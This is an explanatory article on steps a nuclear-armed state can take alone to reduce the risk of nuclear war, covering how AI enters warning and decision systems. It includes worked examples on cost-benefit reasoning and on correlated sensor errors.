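# Unilateral nuclear risk reduction in the age of AI: what a nuclear-armed state can do without a negotiating partner

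## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters them

Unilateral nuclear risk reduction is the set of steps to make nuclear war less likely that a nuclear-armed state can decide on, carry out and benefit from without another government's agreement or matching action. This excludes treaties and hotlines, which need a partner. Many of the steps now under discussion respond to artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies new to military use. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, groups AI with cyber operations, space weapons, autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles and quantum technology. It proposes four families of unilateral measures: better risk assessment, posture reviews and plans that account for the new technologies,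 exercises that use them, and more resilient systems. Whether any of these measures would help depends on how leaders make nuclear decisions and which parts of that process software can change.

### From sensor to order

A state makes nuclear decisions through its nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that allow a president to make informed and executable nuclear decisions. The American system has grown piecemeal since the radar lines of the 1950s and last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. It consists of roughly 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Sustaining and modernising them will cost an estimated $154 billion between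 2025 and 2034. Far more is public about this system than about any other country's, so an attack on the United States most clearly illustrates how nuclear decisions are made.

If another state launches long-range missiles at American territory, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then find the missiles in mid-flight and track them. Officers assess the data using a system that merges the satellite and radar feeds. Under a rule called "dual phenomenology", a warning should rest on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, because a fault that causes a false detection by an infrared sensor should not cause the same false detection by a radar.

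If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who describe the possible attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, explains the options for a response. Only the president has the authority to order a launch.

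*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the president would then choose. A military aide always stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans, authentication codes and communication equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and selects an option. Some options come from a library of ready-made plans, and STRATCOM's planners can also adapt plans to the crisis. Command centres send the order as a coded message to missile silos, bombers and submarines, using land lines, undersea cables, hardened satellites and aircraft that serve as command posts and relays. The crews then carry out the order.

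A land-based missile would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Detecting the attack, assessing it and carrying out the mechanical steps of a launch would use up much of the half hour. Analysts cited in the service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

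That limit applies only if the president wants to reply before the incoming warheads land. Launch under attack usually means launching on warning data, before the warheads arrive. American planners wanted the option during the Cold War because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, they believed that deterrence required an ability to retaliate even against a massive Soviet attack that came with little warning. Critics outside government answer that the time pressure could cause a mistaken launch. Hays uses the terms differently, calling a launch on confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning" and keeping "launch under attack" for a reply after the first detonations. A third option is to ride out the whole strike and then respond. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves open which one a president would pick, believing that an uncertain adversary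 is less likely to gamble on a surprise attack.

### The always/never requirement

NC3 has to meet two competing demands, known as the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never detonate or launch otherwise. Each additional lock or code helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but it could also block a valid order after an attack has destroyed half the network. Additional routes for sending orders make a valid order more likely to get through, but they also give an intruder more places to try to break in.

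Three kinds of unintended use can follow when something goes wrong:

- Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody decided on. A fire in a weapons store that sets off a warhead would be a case.
- Unauthorised use is a launch that somebody intends but has no authority to order. The classic fear is the rogue commander, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, notes that past American reforms aimed at preventing such a launch and at preventing mistakes in silos, on submarines and aboard bombers.
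- Inadvertent use is a launch that the legitimate authority does order, because of an error. A president who retaliates against an attack that exists only in a faulty computer would be an example, and US warning systems did produce false evidence of large attacks in the late 1970s.

Inadvertent use is hard to fit into the always/never requirement. As Cortino and Murphy state it, the "never" half rules out a launch without presidential authority and a launch by accident, but not a launch ordered by mistake. A mistaken order carries the right codes, crews have every reason to obey it, and the locks that would stop a rogue officer don't block it. Protection against such an order depends on the quality of the warning and the time available to doubt it before the order is given. Most of the uses of AI now under discussion for NC3 also come before the order.

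### Five decisions in an escalating war

Planning for a surprise attack has shaped much of the hardware, but Durkalec and colleagues consider a regional conventional war that escalates the most likely route to nuclear war. In such a war, a leader could face at least five separate nuclear decisions.

The earliest decision is whether to send a nuclear signal, or answer one, through a public statement, an exercise or a higher state of alert. Such signals have a mixed record. Soviet leaders noticed the large American nuclear alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they seem to have been more impressed by the general mobilisation around the Caribbean. The next decision is whether to cross the nuclear threshold with a limited strike, which might be anything from a demonstration explosion that kills nobody to an attack on important infrastructure. A leader might consider this because defeat is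 close, or because they fear the enemy is about to destroy their country's nuclear forces. The other side must then decide whether to respond with a proportionate nuclear strike, a much larger one or a non-nuclear attack, or simply to continue the war. If fighting goes on, either side may consider wider strikes, possibly with dozens of weapons and against the enemy's homeland. The last decision is whether to escalate to all-out war, which could mean hundreds of detonations.

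These decisions might follow one another quickly, but several would probably leave a leader more than ten minutes. The time available matters for AI because a tool that saves time is most useful when time is shortest, and may be of very little use when a government can wait until the next day.

At each of the five points, Durkalec and colleagues separate the *context* of the decision from the *choice*. Context covers the conditions that affect how a person decides without changing what the person wants. They borrow the idea from research on decision-making, which has found that people take riskier bets to avoid losing a sum of money than to win the same sum. In a nuclear decision, the context has three parts: how well the leader understands the situation, how much opportunity there is to deliberate, and how firmly the leader controls the country's own forces. The leader then chooses between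 restraint and what the report calls resolve by comparing the strategic benefits of each, the risk of escalation, and what the forces can carry out.

One technology can change both the context of a decision and the choice itself. Software that sorts satellite images faster changes the context by giving a leader a better view of the battlefield. If the images also reveal where the enemy keeps its mobile missile launchers, the software changes the choice by making a strike on those launchers feasible.

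The most useful result in the report is that the same combination of technologies favours escalation before anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but restraint in responding to an enemy's limited first strike. The combination consists of AI-enabled surveillance that locates targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and space weapons and cyber tools that disrupt the enemy's defences and command systems. Before any nuclear use, it gives a leader a reason to strike early, because the targets are known, the missiles will probably get through, and the damage around the targets may be small enough to look tolerable. If the enemy has already struck first with a limited attack, the combination lets the leader respond with a small, precise strike. Without it, a disproportionate strike might be the only nuclear reply that the military could be confident of delivering.

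The tailored reply is restrained only in a relative sense, since it is still a nuclear strike. The tools may also not survive long enough to be used for it. A cyber weapon may work only once, a long war wears down sensors and satellites, and losing one tool can make the others useless, as when a decision-support program no longer receives reliable surveillance data.

The framework's central table crosses the five decisions with the three parts of context and the three considerations behind the choice, and all thirty cells contain the same entry, a plus and a minus. Durkalec and colleagues acknowledge that each of their hypotheses about the disruptive effects of these technologies has a counter-hypothesis, so the framework works well as a checklist but poorly as a forecast. They also wrote in early 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, and treated machine learning essentially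 as a powerful instrument for data analysis. Their distinction between context and choice has aged better than their list of technologies, because it can be used to ask which part of a decision any new tool would alter.

### What AI does in nuclear command today

US officials have been fairly open about what they want from AI, but much less open about what they have installed. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told an intelligence conference that the military was developing AI-enabled tools for decision support, meaning software that sorts information, forecasts outcomes or proposes options to a human decision maker. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also reports his comment a month later that, if a president asked how to carry out some course of action, he would much rather come back with options in a couple of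 minutes than in a couple of hours. He said machine learning could help him understand intelligence products and the status of his own forces faster, and denied that STRATCOM had, or would ever have, anything like the computer that runs the arsenal in the film *WarGames*.

Other officers described uses further along the chain. At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at the Air Force command for bombers and land-based missiles, proposed that AI pick the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the forces. He argued that a human operator could not tell which of the many available paths an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and also saw uses in cybersecurity. All of them promised that a human would decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

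Neuman wants a machine to choose the route because a person cannot judge it, but he also wants a person in the process because a machine that receives corrupted data may produce a bad result that nobody can detect. He proposes that the person make sure the data in transmission are exactly right. That would protect the content of an order, but it is harder to see how the same person could check the machine's choice of route.

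Most of these are plans. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, Cotton referred to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that his forces had not yet adopted it throughout. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described adoption in the future tense.

Analysts describe wider use of AI than the officials do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that simpler forms of AI are already used in parts of NC3, including early-warning sensors, and may spread to decision support as confidence grows. None of the officers in TWZ's account mentioned AI in the warning sensors. The two accounts may be compatible, because an analyst can classify software that recognises patterns in sensor data as AI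 while the engineer who maintains it classifies it as ordinary signal processing. But the claim about sensors still rests on the analysts' account, and it does not establish how much any such software can affect a warning.

Hays writes that US planners envision AI that would combine data from many radars and satellites and divide the tracking among them. The new satellite networks will include many cheaper sensors that have not passed the strict certification required of today's warning satellites. A report from one of the certified satellites might be enough to wake the president. Nobody has yet settled how much weight to give lower-quality data from the new networks, or how to certify AI that helps combine it.

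AI is more clearly in use in the systems around NC3. TWZ reports that tools already help the US military monitor domestic airspace, process intelligence and manage maintenance and logistics. These tools may matter more than their distance from the weapons suggests, because an intelligence assessment can shape what a president believes about an enemy's intentions without passing through anything an engineer would label NC3. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the spread of AI across nuclear command "and beyond" may give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them. In the Livermore terms, such tools affect the context of the decision, so a promise that a human will make the choice does not cover them.

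An adversary's AI can also affect the process. Cortino and Murphy warn that it could disrupt orders or sensor data, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks on parts of the system could look like the start of a larger attack and might be blamed on the wrong state. A government would face this problem even if it kept all AI out of its own command system.

Very little is public about other nuclear-armed states. China and Russia both contributed to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons. According to Cortino and Murphy's summary, China wrote about the duty to manage AI's risks in general, and Russia proposed a definition and legal limits. Neither described the software its warning officers use. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not cover the steps leading up to that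 decision. Durkalec and colleagues assume that nuclear powers are similar enough for a general analysis, and they judge that nuclear use in all the major ones would probably require a positive decision by the national leader. That seems reasonable for the broad sequence from warning to order, but it is a weak basis for judging how far Moscow or Beijing has automated the steps in between.

### Arms control after New START

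Governments are now considering these technologies without a treaty on the largest arsenals. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026 (dated from the six-month anniversary marked in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a successor. Washington wanted a new arrangement that included China, which has consistently refused three-way reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must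 never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame for it and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball, writing for the December issue of the association's journal, found no negotiations under way in any format.

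## What makes a measure unilateral, and why it needs no partner

Under a strict definition, a measure is unilateral if one state can decide on it, carry it out, and gain from it whatever other states do. Writers on arms control use the word more loosely, applying it both to a state's repair of its own warning computers and to a missile cut made in the hope that a rival will make a similar one.

Older definitions of a unilateral measure tend to leave out whether it benefits the state that takes it. Bunn and Holloway's Stanford working paper, *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), takes most of its definition from a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. In 1985 those experts wrote that perhaps the most important element of a unilateral disarmament measure was that it was "not a formally negotiated course of action". That describes only how a state reaches its decision. A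 state can act without negotiating and still depend entirely on another state's response for any benefit.

### Six cases

A fail-safe review is clearly a unilateral measure. In such a review, a state searches its own nuclear weapons and command systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that campaigns for these reviews, notes that they "do not require negotiation or agreement among states". The United States finished one in 2024. A government that finds and repairs a faulty safeguard is safer even if no rival ever hears of the repair, but a review reduces risk only if the government acts on its findings.

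A one-sided pledge is a harder case because part of its benefit depends on rivals. China, for example, promised on its own never to use nuclear weapons first. If such a promise changes a state's own plans and training, it removes some ways of blundering into nuclear use without anyone else's cooperation. But it is also meant to reassure rivals, and it can do that only if they believe it. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium of official proposals, records that several governments want to see declarations put into practice before they treat them as credible.

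De-alerting means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch. A state can do this alone, and it gains time to discover that a warning was false. Waiting is dangerous if a rival keeps its own missiles ready and could destroy the slower force on the ground, but much less so if most of the force is in submarines at sea. De-alerting alone is therefore a net gain for some arsenals and not for others, which may be why some governments propose it as a national policy and others as an agreement with measurable steps and a timetable.

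A hotline needs a partner, so it isn't a unilateral measure. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, as did Washington and Beijing in 1998. Each government can protect its own equipment and train its own operators, but it can't supply the person at the other end. The same is true of the risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union set up to exchange military notifications. The American centre handled about 24,000 notifications in connection with New START, and neither government could have carried out that exchange alone.

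Notifying a rival of exercises comes closer to being unilateral. A 1989 agreement obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 14 days' notice of any major exercise by their strategic forces. A state could send such notices without an agreement and without receiving any in return. But the notices would help only if the rival read and believed them, so notification fails the test of gain by a fairly narrow margin.

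The hardest case is a warhead cut made in the hope of a reply. Bunn and Holloway call such steps "reciprocal unilateral measures" (the best known are the American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991), and they describe three strategies behind them:

- Under "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT, a state announces that it has taken 50 warheads off its missiles, says that it plans to remove more, and invites its rival to do something similar. It continues for several steps even if no answer comes.
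- Under tit-for-tat, it removes the 50 warheads, makes sure that the rival notices, and removes more only after an equivalent response.
- Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 warheads if the rival removes 100 or does something equivalent.

A conditional offer is not unilateral even in how it is carried out, because the state leaves the warheads on its missiles until the rival acts. With GRIT and tit-for-tat, the state decides and acts alone, but whether it gains without a response depends on whether it needed the warheads it gave up. If they were surplus, it gains even if the rival ignores the gesture, because it has fewer weapons to guard and maintain. If it needed them and gave them up only to get a response, it is betting that the rival will reciprocate. A measure can still be unilateral if the state hopes for a reply, so long as the measure would have been worth taking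 without one. Bunn and Holloway also observe that in most of the cases where the other side did respond, the two governments had talked beforehand, so some famous "unilateral" steps were not entirely unilateral.

### Unilateral steps among official proposals

Opatowski's compendium, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts proposals that governments made between 2015 and 2024 into eight categories. She says that the categories overlap and that she has not evaluated the proposals. She also does not divide them by whether a state needs a partner. The three tests divide them roughly as follows.

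| UNIDIR category | Steps a state can take and gain from alone | Steps that need other states |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and disarmament | Retiring surplus warheads | Treaties, verification, strategic dialogue |
| Multilateral agreements and commitments | Very little; a state can close its test sites, but most of the gain lies in others' restraint | Test-ban treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones |
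| Crisis prevention and management | Very little | Hotlines, data exchanges, advance notice of launches and exercises |
| Transparency and confidence-building | Declassifying past accidents and close calls, if its own officials learn from them | Inspections, mutual visits, agreements on incidents at sea |
| Doctrinal and declaratory measures | Reviewing doctrine to give nuclear weapons a smaller role | Mutual no-first-use agreement, joint statements |
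| Operational measures | Safer storage, more secure command systems | Agreed timetables for de-alerting |
| Technological governance | Assessing new technology before adopting it | Common rules for military AI |
| Outreach and research | Studying the pathways to nuclear use | Joint work on verifying disarmament |

Some measures that two governments adopted together would also work if only one adopted them. In 1994 the United States and Russia declared that they would stop aiming ballistic missiles at each other, so that a missile launched by accident would come down in the open ocean. Either state would benefit from doing this alone, because it would much prefer a missile it launched by mistake to land in the sea, whatever the other side's missiles are aimed at.

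Arms control, stockpile cuts and strategic dialogue are among the subjects that governments raise most often. These need a partner, except for some stockpile cuts. Research and outreach get less attention. This probably reflects where governments were speaking as much as the merits of the measures. Opatowski drew on UN resolutions, official statements and papers for meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where governments mostly tell other governments what they would like them to do. A defence ministry has little reason to announce there that it has fixed a fault in its own command system.

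### The Livermore scheme

Durkalec and colleagues doubt that states will soon reach a comprehensive agreement on the new technologies, because states have historically adopted comprehensive arms control only after a disruptive technology had appeared and spread widely. In the meantime, they recommend four groups of unilateral measures, whose primary benefit is that any nuclear decision maker can use them "regardless of the security environment or the adversaries' willingness to negotiate".

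Risk assessment comes first in their scheme because a government can't reduce a risk it doesn't understand. They want officials to study the risks and potential benefits of the new technologies through every phase of a war, and they warn that reluctance to talk frankly about escalation can itself add to the danger. The second family of measures is planning. Governments would use their periodic reviews of nuclear posture to find out which combinations of technologies create unwanted risks, which reduce them, and which might offer an alternative to using a nuclear weapon. They could then change procurement and operational plans in light of the findings. The third family is exercises, which would include the new tools in nuclear drills, tabletop games and simulations. The last is resilience, the ability to keep gathering information, consulting allies, making decisions and preventing unauthorised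 acts when systems fail or come under attack.

The scheme is not entirely unilateral, because some of the wargames that Durkalec and colleagues have in mind would bring several governments together, and consulting allies requires their participation. Resilience measures change equipment and procedures directly, whereas assessments, posture reviews and exercises mainly produce knowledge, which helps only if somebody with a budget acts on it. Durkalec and colleagues also describe that knowledge as "homework" that could show governments which uses of technology are dangerous enough to be worth limiting by agreement later.

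### Restraint without negotiation

The idea that arms control need not begin with a treaty goes back at least to 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave it its best-known form in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints their definition, which presents arms control as an enlargement of military strategy and does not require an agreement. It is based on the recognition that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. Some of their contemporaries disagreed. Robert Bowie defined arms control as covering "any agreement among several powers" to regulate their military capability, and Donald Brennan thought of it as a cooperative or multilateral approach to armament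 policy. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* still calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it allows for one-sided steps meant to draw out a response.

Schelling and Halperin went further, writing that almost every objective of arms control was equally an objective of "our unilateral military plans and policies" (quoted in Jervis, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). On this view, a general who wants fewer false alarms is working on the same problem as a diplomat who wants a treaty against surprise attack.

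Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, contains two versions of the idea, which are easily confused. It lists things the United States could do unilaterally: improve its warning, keep close control of its forces, protect them against attack, avoid having to decide in haste, and prevent accidents and the mistaken decisions that might follow. Nearly everything on the list would fit into the Livermore scheme. But most of the essay is about a tacit bargain in which one side restrains itself only as long as the other does. Schelling's main example was the moratorium on nuclear tests then in force between Washington and Moscow. There was no signed agreement or right of inspection, yet each side held back, partly because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

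The moratorium was informal, but it fails the test of gain, since each government's restraint was valuable largely because the other also showed restraint. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article on arms races that did not end in war, likewise treats unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as separate strategies. Present-day proposals for unilateral risk reduction descend from Schelling's list, while cuts made in the hope that a rival will reciprocate descend from the moratorium.

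### The independence argument

Durkalec and colleagues state the conclusion that a nuclear-armed state can act whatever its rival does, without setting out all the steps that lead to it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some of the risk of nuclear war comes from a state's own errors.
2. The state can reduce that part of the risk by itself.
3. Doing so does not weaken its deterrent.
4. So the state has reason to act whatever its rival does.

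There is good evidence that states make dangerous errors of their own. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes, and according to Jervis this incident convinced President Kennedy that he could not let the situation continue. The American false alarms of the late 1970s are another example, although commanders met to weigh the evidence and did not launch.

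A sceptic can accept all this and still think such errors are a side issue. Leaders might start a nuclear war on purpose, because they are losing a conventional one or because nobody deterred them. Jervis considers both this view and the theory of accidental war, noting that threats and insecurity may have produced the war of 1914 but British conciliation helped produce the war of 1939. Durkalec and colleagues themselves consider escalation from a regional war the most likely route to nuclear use. None of this refutes the first premise, which requires only that a state's own errors contribute some of the risk, but it does limit how much safety a state can gain by correcting them. The routes also overlap, since a false warning would be easiest to believe during a regional war.

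One objection to the second premise is that few errors are caused by one state alone. The Soviet officer's act was so dangerous because an American aircraft was flying over a Soviet-defended island in the middle of a crisis. A rival can also feed false data into a warning system or build missiles whose warheads nobody can identify in flight. Still, Moscow could have kept tighter control over who was allowed to fire. A government can also decide how much evidence it requires before it acts, whatever its sensors pick up. If it uses AI to help sort warning data, it adds a possible source of error that it can test, restrict or remove without another state's consent.

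A state may also misjudge the effects of its own measure. Schelling warned that a network of warning systems built for reassurance might give too many false alarms, and that a satellite welcomed for the warning it provides could look a year later like a targeting aid for a surprise attack. This is more a reason to repeat the assessment as the technology changes than an argument against acting alone.

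The claim about deterrence is the weakest of the three, because it holds for some measures and not for others. An extra safeguard may delay a valid order, and a slower force may be easier to destroy. Some strategists also regard a degree of instability as useful. Jervis cites Colin Gray, who held that Washington could not accept a nuclear balance so stable that it ruled out striking first, since the United States has promised to defend allies. Schelling argued that a limited military move frightens an opponent partly because events might run out of control, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If that risk helps to deter opponents, a state that makes its forces less prone to error slightly weakens its deterrent.

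The loss is probably small. A computer fault that could start a war when there is no crisis puts no useful pressure on anyone, and a war between nuclear powers would remain hard to control even if every warning system worked perfectly. Many measures also help deterrence. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have jointly described the safety and security of their weapons as essential to a credible deterrent, and Durkalec and colleagues expect resilient systems to remove vulnerabilities that might invite attack. The third premise is therefore best treated as a condition to check for each measure. Better protection for a communications link will usually meet it, but a rule that slows every launch may not.

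Even if all three premises hold, a government might prefer to hold a measure back to trade later. That makes sense for a weapon the rival wants eliminated. It makes much less sense for a fault in the government's own warning system, because the government would endanger itself by leaving the fault in place. A more serious worry is that the rival may misread the measure and respond in a way that creates new risks. Cost also matters, and a simple model shows how.

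### A worked example

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, A and B, face three independent sources of nuclear war. Each year A's own errors carry a 0.3% chance of causing one, B's errors carry another 0.3%, and the interaction between them, such as each side misreading the other's alerts, carries 0.2%. The chance of war in a year is then

1 − (0.997 × 0.997 × 0.998) ≈ 0.80%.

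If A halves the risk from its own errors to 0.15%, the total becomes

1 − (0.9985 × 0.997 × 0.998) ≈ 0.65%.

If B does the same, the total drops again, to about 0.50%. A's measure removes roughly 0.15 percentage points whether or not B acts. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war would be about 21% if neither acted, 18% if only A did, and 14% if both did.

A decides whether the measure is worthwhile by comparing what it would give up with the loss it can expect to avoid. If A would lose 10,000 units of whatever it values in a nuclear war, removing 0.15 percentage points of risk saves it an expected 15 units a year. If B takes its own measure, A saves another 15 without giving up anything more.

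| A's yearly result | B does nothing | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 0 | +15 |
| A acts, at a cost of 10 | +5 | +20 |
| A acts, at a cost of 20 | −5 | +10 |

At a cost of 10, acting is better for A in both columns, so A doesn't need to predict B's behaviour. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. In general, A should act alone when the reduction in the risk of war, multiplied by A's loss from a war, exceeds the cost of acting.

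At a cost of 20, A does better by doing nothing in both columns. But if B would also lose 10,000 units in a war, A's measure saves B 15 units as well, and the joint saving of 30 exceeds the cost. A bears all of that cost but counts only its own half of the benefit. If B reasons the same way, both do nothing and each ends up with 0, when each could have had +10 if both had acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement. Countries outside the rivalry would suffer in a nuclear war too, so the total loss from inaction is larger than these figures show.

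The shortfall may not matter much for a review or a software test, because either costs very little compared with any plausible loss from a nuclear war. It is more likely to matter when a measure has a military disadvantage, such as giving up speed or options that commanders value.

The result also depends on the interaction risk staying at 0.2%. If B mistook A's improvements for preparations to fight and raised its own alert level, the interaction risk might rise. At 0.35%, the total risk would be back at 0.80%, and A's spending would not have reduced it.

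Suppose instead that a measure works only on the interaction. It again costs A 10 units, but it removes 0.15 percentage points of risk if B adopts it too and none if B does not. A gains 5 units on balance if B joins in and loses 10 if B does not, so A should go ahead only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to join in. Schelling's example of a force built to react slowly and wait out a crisis is partly like this. He thought it might not be a bad policy to follow unilaterally but would be worth more if the enemy followed it too, and he called it "to some extent" a conditional policy.

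## Assessing the risks of AI in warning and decision making

A government can judge whether a safeguard is worthwhile only if it has some idea of how much danger its own systems create. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, and AI makes that risk harder to assess. A government can, on its own, question its engineers and officers systematically, model how separate faults might combine into a launch, or compare its forces with a rival's to work out how the two would interact. The comparison depends on guesses about the rival's systems.

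### The Guardrails and Self-Assessment framework

In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) describe a checklist for such questioning, which they wrote for the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based organisation of past, present and future European leaders. They intend it for any state that wants to examine its own NC3 and nuclear decision making, and write that states can apply it without negotiating or coordinating with other nations.

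An assessment starts with choosing the technologies. Bianco and Paul cover six: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, counter-space weapons, offensive cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies. They leave out hypersonic missiles, which Durkalec and colleagues had included, because some ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed and analysts disagree about how much the newer weapons add. They want officials to consider the six together, because a simultaneous deepfake and cyberattack may do more harm than either alone.

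Officials then look for risks at three levels:

- Technology-inherent risks come from the equipment. They include malfunction, vulnerability to cyberattack and a shortage of computing power.
- Operational risks come from the way people use it. Officers may trust a system too much or too little, fail to tell genuine data from fakes, lose the skill to work without it, or never have had proper training.
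- Strategic risks concern stability and the balance of power. The framework has seven, among them hasty deployment under competitive pressure and dependence on private companies.

A single fault can pass through all three levels if, for example, a model misreads a sensor, an officer accepts the output, and the government raises its alert level.

For each risk, the framework sets out up to four kinds of "guardrails": assessments, awareness raising and training, best practices, and public pledges. Each guardrail comes with open-ended questions. Bianco and Paul hope to persuade France, the United Kingdom and the United States to adopt the guardrails, and they offer the questions to governments that would refuse to do so but might still audit themselves in private. A few of the guardrails are not unilateral, such as the direct lines between adversaries listed among the best practices.

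### One warning tool and the questions it faces

In this hypothetical example, a state plans to install an AI model that uses data from infrared satellites and ground radars to give duty officers the probability that a missile attack is under way. The questions below are shortened from the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, and the right-hand column shows what the state would have to find out to answer them.

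| Risk | Question | What the state would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | What metrics and benchmarks validate its accuracy in testing? | Its false-alarm and detection rates for satellite data, for radar data, and for both together |
| Malfunction | Which functions need backup? | Whether officers can still see the raw sensor data if the model fails |
| Cyberattack | How does the state test for vulnerabilities? | Whether testers have tried to make the model report a false attack, and to make it miss a real one |
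| Difficulty of attribution | How well can investigators determine an attack's origin, nature and intent? | Whether they could do so within minutes |
| Overreliance | Do measurable indicators of overreliance exist? | How often officers overrule the model in drills where it is wrong |
| Geopolitics | How does the state enforce the tool's defined uses? | Whether anyone could start using a data-sorting tool to recommend alert levels |
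| Private control | Has the state analysed the risks of private-sector control? | Whether a contractor can update the model without a new round of tests |
| Autonomy | Do clear protocols for human override exist? | Who may overrule the model, and whether its warning still goes up the chain when they do |

Several of these answers could lead directly to a fix. For example, if the state finds that officers cannot see the raw data, it can give them access.

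However, the questions have no pass mark. Many begin with "how effectively" or "how comprehensively", and an official who is proud of a system can simply rate it highly. A government could make the questions more useful by setting numerical thresholds before the tests begin and having people outside the programme answer the questions.

The questions about malfunction are also incomplete, because they cover how robust the backup systems are but not whether a backup shares data or software with the system it is supposed to replace. That may be the most important question to ask about an early-warning tool.

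Bianco and Paul do not name any state that has used the framework, though a government that used it for a private audit would have little reason to say so. They write that the framework's true test is whether political leaders and military operators accept it.

### What a second sensor proves

A calculation with invented figures shows why shared components matter. Suppose that the chance of a real missile attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time, and it gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

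(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.999999 × 0.001)] ≈ 0.1%.

In a million days the state can expect about one real attack and a thousand false alarms, so nearly every alarm is false even though the sensor is quite accurate. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) recommends this kind of reasoning for accident warnings in general. She combines an analysis of the underlying risk with the signal's rates of false positives and false negatives.

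With a second sensor that is just as accurate and errs independently, a real attack will trigger both about 98% of the time, and both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. When both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 50%. This large increase is the reason for dual phenomenology, the American two-source rule.

The jump in the probability of attack depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If the second sensor gives a false alarm one in every ten times the first one does, both will give a false alarm together a hundred times in a million days, and an alarm from both will imply only about a 1% chance of attack.

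| When the first sensor errs, the second also errs | Both give a false alarm about once every | Chance of a real attack when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 2,700 years | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | 270 years | 9% |
| 1 time in 10 | 27 years | 1% |
| Every time | 2.7 years | 0.1% |

Each sensor's accuracy is the same in every row, and only the correlation between the sensors' errors changes. When two safeguards fail together because they share a cause, engineers call it a correlated failure.

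If both feeds pass through the same AI model, the model can be such a cause. It might misclassify an unusual heat pattern as a launch and then treat an ambiguous radar track as confirmation. The officer would see both a satellite and a radar warning, but would have little more evidence than one of them provides. If just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault in the model that also corrupts the second feed, the chance that an attack is real when both feeds indicate one falls from 50% to about 8%.

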